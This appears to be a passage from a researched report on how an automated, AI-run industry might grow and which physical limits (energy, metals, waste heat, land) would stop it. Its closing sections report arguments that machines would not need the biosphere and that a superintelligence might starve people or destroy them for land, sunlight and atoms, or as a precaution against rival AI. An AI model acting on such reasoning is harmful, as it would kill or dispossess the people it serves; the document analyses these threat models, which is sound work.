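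Other commenters doubted that chip production could keep up. One argued that the industry is very complex and has long lead times, and that higher spending might not scale it up fast enough, so it could become the bottleneck after a few doublings even if it was not one at first. Binder, replying as djbinder, answered that chips are only a small part of the equipment the economy needs, so it could build many more chip plants in advance. But he added that he had not looked into this in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger category.

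The commenter has a point, because input-output tables measure purchases by price, and a cheap part can still stop production if only a few factories in the world can make it. Chips are already scarce, and Kauf lists them among the bottlenecks for data centres. But such shortages tend to last years rather than decades, and an automated industry could also use older kinds of chip that are easier to make.

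### The first doubling takes longer

The rates in the table apply to an economy that has already shifted towards machinery and metals. Today's economy mostly makes goods and services for consumers, and it has few of the machine tools that robot factories would need. Binder separately calculated how quickly it could make that shift, using 71 broader sectors. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

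Electricity is the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and each new power station ties up a lot of equipment. The four-year figure also depends on the assumptions. If people's consumption stays at its present level and new equipment starts working immediately, the first doubling takes 4.3 years with present working hours and 2.4 years if plants run day and night. When Binder allowed for half-year construction delays and let people consume half of the output, the doubling time for plants running day and night rose to 4.3 years.

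Construction delays matter more as growth speeds up. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a simple economy in which new equipment starts work only after a delay of τ years. If the economy would grow at a rate a without the delay, its actual rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × τ)

With a half-year delay, an economy that could otherwise grow at 1.0 a year grows at 0.70. Making its equipment ten times as productive raises the rate only to about 2.7, because the delay cancels most of the gain. AI systems could shorten the delay by removing paperwork and keeping construction robots working at night, but concrete would still need time to harden and new chip plants would still need time to reach good yields.

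Toby Ord (2026) reaches a related result for AI research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. Growth can speed up for a long time while the generation time stays the same. But it can't approach infinity at a fixed date, as some economic models imply, unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The mathematics applies to any feedback loop, and a loop that includes building a factory takes at least as long as the construction.

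Companies might also be slow to adopt the new machines. Binder thinks this would only delay rapid growth by a few years, much less than the uncertainty about when full automation will be possible. Governments could cause a longer delay. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation seriously but consider it unlikely to hold growth down for decades, because any country that didn't join in the restrictions would gain so much. They compare such restrictions with England's attempt to stop textile machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country. Smugglers got around the ban for decades, and England had repealed it by the 1840s.

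That is only one precedent, and machines that fit in crates are easier to smuggle than a chip industry. Even a successful delay would only postpone the environmental effects of expansion, unless people or AI systems used the time to agree on limits.

### Cheaper machines and short-lived solar panels

The estimates so far assume that robots use the production methods of 2017, which companies chose because labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. An automated industry would have reasons to use different methods. It would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and it would have little use for a machine that lasts 30 years, because for almost all of that time the economy would be thousands or millions of times as large as when the machine was built.

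Cheap robots would also make some older methods economical again. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines such changes and estimates a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need, which by itself gives 0.88 a year, including construction delays. The other changes rest on rougher assumptions, such as how flimsy a machine can be and still do its job.

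Binder then asked how far better technology could push this, starting with energy. The energy payback time of a power source is the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. A solar farm with a payback time of T years could add 1/T of its own size each year if it used all of its energy to make more panels. An economy that runs on those panels therefore cannot keep growing faster than 1/T per year. If T is one year, doubling takes at least 0.69 years, and it will take longer in practice because the economy also needs energy for other things.

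Binder calculates a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year for today's industry, assuming it runs day and night without offices and ignoring construction delays. This is higher than any rate in the table because it leaves out the equipment that serves human workers. If electricity from ordinary solar farms replaces all fuel, the maximum drops to 0.48. Power generation is then the bottleneck. The solar farms take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them, which alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, whereas steelmaking takes less than three weeks to produce the steel it needs for its own expansion.

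A solar power system designed for speed would do much better. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive decades of weather. Binder designed a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Robots would unroll it, staple it to the ground and replace it after a year. It absorbs light with perovskites, crystals that work in layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the whole system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

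That figure leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. A smelter that runs for 20 years spreads its construction energy over an enormous amount of metal. But if the economy grows at a rate g, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old, so there is much less output to spread the energy over. The payback time therefore rises with growth:

T = T₀ + g × S

T₀, the payback time without factories, is 10.4 days in this design. S is 154 square days, based on Binder's estimates of the energy needed to build each kind of plant. Growth is fastest when g × T equals 1, which gives a g of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The time needed to build factories and process materials raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the system, with waits of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time is roughly ten days to a month.

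This is a lower limit on the doubling time of the power system, and the whole economy could easily take longer to double. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which need long supply chains. Nobody has built the system yet. Manufacturers do not make such panels on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, although it would have to last a year. A few of the materials would also become scarce as the system spread.

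An industry that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while one that doubles every 16 days would grow that much in a little over five months and reach any physical limit correspondingly sooner.

### Three stages and two rougher estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, covers more of the path from today's economy to an automated one, with simpler calculations. It describes three stages. At first, AI systems would direct human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, because people would work better, firms would be better run and office workers would move into manual jobs. Each of these changes could multiply output by two or three. Next, robots would take over the physical work and start to build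 more robots. In the last stage, atomic-scale machines would do the building, and they could multiply fastest because small things are quicker to make.

They estimate the doubling time at the start of the robot stage in two ways. American manufacturers own equipment worth about twice the value they add each year, so at that pace they would need about two years to produce as much equipment as they already own. Better management by AI could speed this up two to four times, so the resulting estimate is a year or less.

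Their second estimate starts with a single humanoid robot. It would do the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and is more productive than average. If it costs $100,000, it earns that back in five months. But a growing robot population would also need new factories, and building them quickly is expensive, which raises the payback time to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in robot production could then halve that time, again giving about a year or less.

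Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and they put less weight on the second, so this agreement with Binder's figures is not independent confirmation. Their final judgement is also more cautious than either calculation. They tentatively expect the first doublings to take "a few years, rather than months or decades," which fits well with Binder's four years for electricity. Companies have already achieved a similar pace with some popular products, doubling the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars about every two years.

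They expect doublings to get faster with experience, because most products cost less to make as companies make more of them. From past data, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. They suggest a limit of days or weeks per doubling, because some complex things already copy themselves that quickly: fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But animals find their food ready-made, while robots need manufactured parts such as chips, so Binder's calculation for solar power is better evidence about industry.

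### Who would buy it all?

Samuel Hammond, an economist, argued against such forecasts in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which predates Binder's series and responds to Erdil and Besiroglu and to an earlier report by Davidson. One of his objections is that production has value only if somebody wants the product. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, they would soon make far more than anyone could buy, and their profits would collapse. People also have limited time to enjoy things, so richer people spend more on human services, which do not get cheaper as factories improve.

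This is a good objection to forecasts of gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods at their market price, but it applies less well to forecasts of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would need another purpose. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader asked who would be buying a car every other day, and another answered that arms races and ideological projects have no natural limit on their size. AI systems that controlled their own production could keep building without customers, but only if they had a reason to.

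Hammond also objects to the growth theory behind the forecasts. In the simplest model, output is proportional to the stock of machines raised to some power. If the power is 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If it is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time. Erdil and Besiroglu had argued that the model's predictions are less sensitive to the power than this, because AI researchers would keep improving the technology. By their calculation, growth accelerates as long as the power is above 0.68, even though new ideas are getting harder to find. Hammond replies that the estimate behind that number describes research as it is now, and that the return on adding ever more researchers would fall towards zero.

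Hammond is right that nobody can test these models under such conditions. But Binder's yearly doubling assumes no research. The economy in his calculation grows by making more of the same machines, as the 90 machines in the example do. It would therefore keep growing without new ideas, though they would speed it up.

Hammond also doubts that laws, property rights and other institutions could survive such rapid change. China has grown by more than 10% a year, but it was catching up with richer countries and could copy what they had already done. He expects AI to cause a large but temporary acceleration and finds it hard to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation is about as likely as not to lead to explosive growth by the end of this century, but they warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

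Growth by copying requires that doubling every input doubles output. Two identical factories make twice as much as one, provided the second has its own land, ore and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu list land and energy among the inputs that may not grow along with the machines. For example, an automated industry would have a fixed amount of land for solar panels, however fast its factories could build them.

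## Which physical limits would stop machine expansion, and how soon?

Binder's plastic solar film would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. An area the size of Sweden could supply 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now. All the land on Earth could supply about 6,000 terawatts, just over eight doublings of current use. Better panels would add less than one doubling, because the film would already turn about 25% of bright sunlight into electricity and no two-layer solar cell can exceed about 46%. An expanding industry would probably meet some other limit before it ran out of land.

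### Tin, copper and oil

Binder calculated how much of each of nine elements such a power system would contain at four sizes, and compared the totals with today's known reserves.

| Solar power | Doublings from today | Share of land | Reserves too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 terawatts | 0 | 0.3% | None |
| 100 terawatts | 2.5 | 1.7% | Caesium, iodine |
| 1 petawatt | 5.8 | 17% | Also nickel, tin |
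| 6 petawatts | 8.4 | 100% | Also copper, iron, lead |

Caesium and iodine, which both go into the light-absorbing perovskite layers, would run short first, before output reached 70 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though it costs more to extract, and Binder thinks engineers could design an absorber without caesium. Tin reserves would last to about 480 terawatts and nickel reserves to about 540. Known nickel resources, which include poorer deposits, are at least two and a half times the reserves. Mineral lumps on one part of the Pacific floor hold another 270 million tonnes of nickel, although no company had mined them commercially by 2025.

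Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only once panels covered most of the land, but covering that much would take copper that nobody has found yet. The 1.5 billion tonnes of resources in his comparison would be enough for 1.7 petawatts of panels, which would cover less than a third of the land. Estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Aluminium could also replace much of the copper. To carry the same current, an aluminium wire has to be thicker than a copper one, but it weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

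These totals cover one set of equipment, which Binder designed to last a year. A 100-terawatt system would contain 88 million tonnes of copper. If robots threw away the old copper every year, today's reserves would last eleven years, so an industry of that size would have to recycle nearly all its copper. The totals also leave out the robots, factories and computers that would use the power.

Poorer ores take more equipment to mine. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and machines would require mining about that much again. Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would be working ore with only 0.15% copper, and that each tonne of metal would need about three times as much mining equipment as now. The geologist Brian Skinner argued that below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mill can sort out.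 Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and freeing them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Nickel and tin have a similar barrier, but iron and aluminium do not.

Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so Binder argues that even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow growth. He estimates that realistic increases for metals would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. A reader of his series objected that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. The 1% figure is reassuring only for metals that have a substitute or a large supply of slightly poorer ore, which includes most bulk industrial metals.

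Oil is the only resource that Binder expects to run truly short. People have already extracted about half of the 3,100 billion barrels he counts as recoverable. Building a second copy of the world's buildings and equipment by present methods would use up to 1,000 billion barrels, and building four more copies would use at least 2,500 billion, which is more than remains. Natural gas could support an economy about eight times as large as today's, and coal could support a far larger one.

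Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would become a limit sooner. If emissions doubled every year for five years from their 2025 level, they would total about 2,500 billion tonnes over that period, roughly as much as people have emitted since 1850. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) cites an estimate that burning all the fossil fuels would raise the concentration to around 2,000 parts per million, nearly five times today's, and warm the planet by 4 to 10 °C.

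### How added energy warms the planet

An industry that gave up fossil fuels would still release heat. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview about a fully automated economy, Wiblin and Harris (2024) single out waste heat as the physical limit that would be hardest to engineer around.

The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a warm surface radiates

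σ × T⁴

watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The planet's temperature is steady when it radiates as much power as it absorbs. It absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, and the average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If industry releases an extra W terawatts, the planet warms until it radiates that power too. Provided that greenhouse gases keep trapping the same share of the surface's heat, the new temperature is

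T = 288 × (1 + W / 121,500)^¼

The Earth's temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so the effect is small at first. Adding 1% to the absorbed power raises the absolute temperature by a quarter of 1%, or about 0.7 °C. That 1% is about 1.2 petawatts, some 60 times the world's present energy use, which would have to double about six times to reach it.

| Doublings of energy use | Added power | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
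|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 19 terawatts | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1.2 petawatts | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 8 | 4.9 petawatts | 4% | 2.8 °C |
| 10 | 19 petawatts | 16% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 78 petawatts | 64% | 38 °C |
| 13.5 | 220 petawatts | 181% | 85 °C |

Feedbacks would make the warming worse. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water. Climate scientists expect feedbacks to multiply the direct warming from carbon dioxide by about two and a half, and a similar factor here would turn 0.7 °C into nearly 2 °C.

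Much of that warming would be delayed, because the oceans take decades or longer to heat up. If an industry doubled its energy use every year, that use would rise from 1% of absorbed sunlight to 16% in four years, before the oceans had fully warmed in response to the first 1%.

### Why the energy source matters

The table assumes all the energy is new to the Earth's surface. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that burning fuel or splitting atoms releases new heat, whereas solar panels and wind turbines redirect heat that the Sun already supplies. Sunlight that falls on bare ground warms it. If a panel turns some of that sunlight into electricity, the energy becomes heat wherever a machine uses it, and the planet's total heat stays the same.

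Zhu and Zhu conclude that solar power is thermodynamically safe for computing, but they leave out the colour of the panels. A panel might reflect a tenth of the sunlight that reaches it, while pale desert sand reflects about a third. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, the panel would absorb nearly 50 watts more than the sand did. That is more than the 40 watts of electricity that Binder's film delivers. Over dark forest, the difference would be close to zero.

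Nuclear power is worse in either place. A fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it releases about three units of new heat for every unit of electricity it delivers. A fusion plant that boiled water to drive turbines would do much the same.

At a large scale, solar panels would warm the planet much less than fission plants producing the same amount of electricity. If the land now reflects about a fifth of the light that reaches it, covering all of it with panels would generate 6 petawatts and warm the planet by a little under 2 °C before feedbacks, ignoring the effects on the plants underneath. Generating that much electricity with fission would warm it by about 10 °C. Engineers could reduce the warming from solar with panels that reflect the infrared light they cannot use, or by brightening other surfaces.

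The heat limit depends on how the industry generates its power. An industry that ran on fission or fusion would warm the Earth noticeably after about five doublings, because of the heat lost in generation. A solar industry would do less damage at any given size, but it could not exceed 6 petawatts on land with Binder's film.

### From data centres to boiling oceans

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate how long energy demand could keep growing at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centres, before it reached each of five physical limits.

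| Limit | What happens when growth reaches it | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on Earth | Demand equals all the sunlight that reaches the planet | 61 |
| Kelvin limit | Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 67 |
| Fuel on Earth | Industry has used up every fuel, including the deuterium in seawater | 147 |
| Dyson limit | Demand equals the Sun's whole output | 204 |
| Asimov limit | Industry would have to reach new stars faster than light | 237 |

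Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, could fuel fusion. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans holds more than twenty million times the energy of all the coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. If energy use grew by 15% a year, that supply would still last less than 150 years.

The arithmetic is sound, but the calculation applies the 15% growth rate of data centres to the energy supply of the whole world, 633 exajoules a year. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The 67-year figure therefore assumes that energy use in steelmaking, heating and transport immediately starts growing as fast as it does in data centres. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about these results, mistakes the starting figure for the demand of data centres alone.

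If only data centres grew, at 15% a year from their 2025 level, they would use about 1.2 petawatts after 67 years, enough to warm the surface by 0.7 °C before feedbacks. It would take more than three further decades to reach boiling point. Nachtrieb and Smith also make a smaller error, which lengthens their estimate. They measure the warming from 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases, instead of the actual 288. Correcting this would shorten their 67 years to about 62.

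The bigger problem is the assumption that the rate would last. Data centres can outgrow the rest of the economy while they are a small part of it, but once they used most of the world's electricity, they could keep growing at that rate only if production of power stations, cables and chips grew just as fast. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that expensive electricity, more efficient chips or a shortage of training data could slow growth, yet they hold the rate constant. Autonomous production could sustain such a rate, or a much higher one, but the recent growth of data centres is no evidence that autonomous production will exist.

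In one simulation, non-AI energy demand grows at 2% a year and AI demand at 15%. Solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100, and fusion plants use up the deuterium by 2200. The model omits pollution and climate, but at those growth rates waste heat would boil the oceans decades before the deuterium ran out.

Naudé estimates that the boiling point would come sooner, about 30 years after the invention of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Naudé assumes that superintelligence would raise economic growth to 35% a year and that energy use would grow nine-tenths as fast, or 31.5%. At that rate, energy use would rise from 18 terawatts to the required 220 petawatts in 30 years. The paper also gives a figure of 26 years, because one step uses 35% for energy growth instead of 31.5%.

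The nine-tenths figure is weakly supported. Naudé describes it as a correlation, which measures how closely energy use and output move together, not how much energy an extra unit of output needs. Computing, in particular, could become far more efficient. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information (the Landauer limit) is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and AI chips are far above it. Naudé is right that a minimum exists, but computing could double many times before reaching it. Heavy industry has less room to improve, since the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy.

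Both papers also treat the boiling point as if the planet would reach it immediately. Heating all the water in the oceans to 100 °C would take more than 70 years at 220 petawatts, though the surface would heat much faster and continued growth would shorten that time. Boiling is the wrong threshold for living things because, as *The Kelvin Limit* notes, the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. In the heat table, 11 °C of warming comes three and a half doublings before boiling, which is less than eight years at Naudé's growth rate.

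### How many robots could the Earth carry?

In their 2025 Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many humanoid robots sunlight could power. They suppose that the robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 10 petawatts, and that each would need 100 watts, the same as a human body. That would be enough for 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 for every person alive. Companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids at the time, so the number could grow a billionfold, through about 30 doublings.

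The estimate is rough and probably too high. Binder's film could not supply ten petawatts even if it covered all the land on Earth, so some panels would have to float on the oceans. Binder assumes that a robot body draws about a kilowatt, which would cut the number of robots to 10 trillion even if mines, smelters and data centres used no power.

Materials would be a difficulty too. At 60 kilograms each, 100 trillion robots would weigh 6 trillion tonnes, more than 20 times the iron in known resources. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to run short before materials do, because carbon, oxygen and nitrogen are enough to build a capable machine, as in the human body. Building robots that way may be possible in principle, but nobody knows how to do it, and an industry using today's materials would have to stop much earlier.

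### Moving industry into space

In orbit, industry would have far more energy and could release its heat away from Earth. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, as the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed, could in principle capture nearly all the rest. After using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, industry could then double its energy use about 31 more times, which would take 143 years at 15% growth, or 31 years if it doubled annually.

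Nachtrieb and Smith call solar collection in space the obvious next step if the growth continues. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company.) But it would avoid heating the Earth only if the energy stayed in space. Power beamed down from sunlight that would have missed the planet would heat the surface just as fusion does. Computing is therefore better suited to orbit than smelting is, since a satellite can send down answers instead of energy or metal.

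Companies have begun to plan for this. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. SpaceX has since applied for permission to launch a whole constellation of AI data centres. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes the company's first design, a 150-kilowatt solar-powered satellite for low Earth orbit, and calls its economics unproven. Computing in orbit could arrive by 2027, according to Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. Experts disagree about whether it is a real opportunity or another cycle of hype, as Wainscott-Sargent (2026) reports in *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?*

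SpaceX would need about 370,000 satellites of that design to match the power that all data centres used in 2025, and eight billion to reach 1.2 petawatts.

Although space is cold, a data centre is harder to cool in orbit than on the ground, where air or water can carry its heat away. Zhu and Zhu note that a vacuum is a very good insulator, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator at 27 °C loses 460 watts per square metre from each side. A 150-kilowatt satellite would need a radiator of at least 160 square metres, and a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre, before counting the heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. A hotter radiator could be much smaller, but the chips have to stay cool enough to work.

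Launch capacity would limit growth more at first. Rockets carried only a few thousand tonnes into orbit in 2025, while moving all of today's data centres there would mean launching 550,000 tonnes if satellites could generate 100 watts per kilogram. Each launch also heats the Earth, and Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbital data centre has to work long enough to spare the planet at least that much heat. This should be easy, because a large methane rocket burns around 1,000 tonnes of fuel to lift 100 tonnes. That is about 500 megajoules per kilogram lifted, which the satellite would generate in two months. But Binder's film has an energy payback time of only ten days, so an industry trying to grow as fast as possible would have a reason to fill the land first.

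Factories on the Moon could avoid most of the launch problem, because escaping the Moon's gravity takes about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram needed to escape the Earth's. If robots there could make panels, radiators and chips from lunar rock, the industry could grow without further supplies from Earth. No such factory exists, and the first one would have to be built with equipment from Earth.

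## Do machines depend on the same Earth that living things need?

As long as factories need human workers, whoever runs them has a practical reason to protect farms, rivers and breathable air. Autonomous production would remove that reason, because machines don't need all the same things from the Earth that people do. AI systems with excellent foresight would then protect what their machines need and whatever else they happen to value.

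### What machines can do without

| | Living things | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Few plants or animals survive much above 50 °C | Work best in cool surroundings but can tolerate more heat |
| Oxygen | Essential for plants and animals | Mostly better off without it |
| Fresh water | Essential | Need some, but can make it from seawater |
| Soil | Essential for nearly all land plants | Indifferent to it, but need the land |
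| Sunlight | Feeds almost all life | Need it, unless they run on nuclear power |
| Stable weather | Harvests and habitats depend on it | Benefit from it, but can rebuild or move |
| Minerals | Need small amounts | Need very large amounts |

Oxygen and moisture together corrode metal. NACE International, an association of corrosion engineers, put the cost of corrosion at about 3.4% of world output in 2013. Steelmaking and some other processes use oxygen, but an industry with plenty of electricity could get it by splitting water, so it would not need the plants and algae that replenish the air. If those plants and algae died, people would run out of food before oxygen, because burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of the oxygen in the air.

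Data centres have traditionally cooled themselves by evaporating water. Nvidia's newest design circulates liquid in a closed loop, which cuts water use from 2.6 million gallons per megawatt a year to almost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?* Mines and chip factories need water too, but desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes only about 3.5 kilowatt-hours. At that rate, replacing all the fresh water people now take from rivers and wells would need 1.6 terawatts, or 8% of world energy supply. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues more generally that with extreme technology, the separate limits on resources would merge into a single limit on energy.

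Machines compete with plants for land and sunlight, even though they have no use for soil. At the world's average yield, a wheat field stores less than 0.2 watts per square metre in its grain, while Binder's solar film would deliver about 40. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a world in which robots are the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels is then more profitable than growing food on it, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. In some regions, pollution also rises to levels that poison people but don't harm machines.

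This story is meant to illustrate a danger, and it assumes that people have already lost their wealth and political power. But its economics are ordinary, since land usually goes to whoever can pay most for it.

Machines benefit from calm weather, because storms break solar panels and floods stop factories, but they don't need a rainy season or a frost-free spring. An industry that replaced its equipment every year and could install the next set elsewhere would lose little from a change in climate that ruined a region's harvests. Machines and living things rarely need the same minerals, though both fertiliser and some lithium batteries contain phosphorus. They compete mostly for the land above the ore, where there are forests and fields.

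A far-sighted machine industry would conserve copper and protect its access to sunlight, but better forecasts would not give it a reason to protect topsoil, because machines don't need it.

### Lovelock's case for a shared interest in a cool planet

The British scientist James Lovelock thought that machines, like living things, would need a habitable Earth. In the 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the planet habitable. His book *Novacene* (2019) extends the idea to electronic beings, which he called cyborgs although he expected them to contain no flesh.

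The Sun has become about 20% brighter over the last 3.5 billion years. Lovelock estimated that this should have heated the Earth's surface to 50 °C, but living things kept it cool by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Much of that carbon ended up in chalk and limestone. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, in the London Review of Books, describes Daisyworld, a computer model that Lovelock and Andrew Watson built to show that this cooling needs no planning. In the model, black daisies absorb heat and do well when the planet is cold. As the Sun brightens, white daisies spread instead and keep the planet cool by reflecting light.

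Lovelock argued that electronic life would need living things to cool the planet as much as people do. Appleyard, a journalist who helped him finish the book, reports that Lovelock compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water. Because silicon chips alone could not regulate the climate, he expected these cyborgs to keep the organic world going. They would be obliged to help cool the planet "in their own interests", he told Science Focus in *James Lovelock*.

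In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, Lovelock gives 47 °C as the highest average temperature at which any kind of life, including silicon-based intelligence, could survive on an ocean planet. He based this limit on the climate, not on when chips overheat. Once the sea surface reached the forties, he expected it to give off so much heat-trapping water vapour that warming would continue until the Earth resembled Venus. Some climate simulations find stable oceans at averages above 47 °C, so the exact figure is doubtful. But there must be some such limit, and today's machines could not work in the steam beyond it.

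The Earth's average temperature is now 15 °C, and people would be in trouble long before it rose by 32 degrees. Energy use would have to double ten to twelve times for waste heat alone to warm the planet that much. Most of the damage to harvests and wildlife would come earlier, at temperatures where machines could still work.

Computers already work in surroundings nearly as hot as Lovelock's limit. ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and cooling, recommends that the air in data centres be no warmer than 27 °C, but a letter from ASHRAE (2025) cites a Microsoft centre in Dublin that operates at 35 °C. Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers accept coolant at 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C. Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the computers therefore need no chillers, which are refrigerators for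 the coolant. The Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) disagrees, and Nvidia concedes that data centres in some climates may need chillers for about 1% of the year.

In air at 47 °C, such a centre would need chillers all the time. Pumping heat from coolant at 45 °C to a radiator at 65 °C takes power equal to at least 6% of the heat moved, and real chillers use a few times that. This is manageable. Cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, according to Business Today's *Nvidia says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* (2026), and the industry still grew quickly. However, chillers don't cool the planet, because they move heat out of a building and add some of their own.

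Chips can also be made to tolerate far more heat. NASA's *Integrated Circuits to Enable Exploration of the Harshest Environments* reports that silicon carbide circuits ran in ovens at 500 °C for over a year, and for 60 days in a chamber that imitated the surface of Venus. But these circuits were very simple. *Yearlong 500 C Operational Demonstration of Up-Scaled 4H-SiC JFET Integrated Circuits* describes chips with 175 or more transistors, while the largest AI chips have over 200 billion. When Neudeck, Chen and colleagues put ten silicon carbide chips on one board, it stopped working at 107 °C while the Venus chamber was still heating up. For now, an AI industry would need cool buildings, though the planet outside them could be hotter.

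Machines also might not need living things to keep the planet cool. Lovelock suggested that cyborgs might cover large areas with mirrors (Powell, 2019, *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*). An industry that could do this would have a substitute for Gaia's cooling. The Sun also brightens by only around 1% every 100 million years, so an AI system would need extreme patience to protect forests for that reason. In Discover's interview *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Lovelock said that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people and might not worry about such a distant future. At that speed, a century would feel like a million years.

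Living things do affect the climate on shorter timescales. Land plants contain about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would add some 200 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and warm the planet by roughly 2 °C. That warming would be serious for people but would add only slightly to a data centre's costs.

Most scientists accept that life shapes the atmosphere, but many doubt the Gaia hypothesis that it tends to do so in its own favour. Watson later suggested that the Earth's climate may have stayed stable by luck, since complex life could only have evolved on a planet where it did. The London Review of Books adds that even if cyborgs needed plants and algae, it is unclear why they would need people.

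Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, says the shared interest will hold "initially at least". According to Powell, Lovelock expected that machines, which need neither oxygen nor water, would later remake the Earth to suit themselves, perhaps with solar generators in place of plants, and that organic life would die out. On this argument, machines have a good reason to prevent a runaway greenhouse effect, but only a weak and temporary one to preserve the living world.

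### Would an AI system pay to keep people alive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would take what living things use unless it cared about them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI system could destroy people without hating them, simply because it wanted their land, sunlight and atoms for something else. He adds that it might also want them out of the way as a precaution, since people who had built one superintelligence could build another.

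Soares also mentions the biosphere's value as fuel, recalling, without having checked, that a square metre of it contains about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight. The true average for land is about six times. A power station would turn less than half of that energy into electricity, so burning every plant on land would yield about as much as Binder's film could generate on the same ground in two weeks. An industry would gain far more from the light and the land than from anything growing there.

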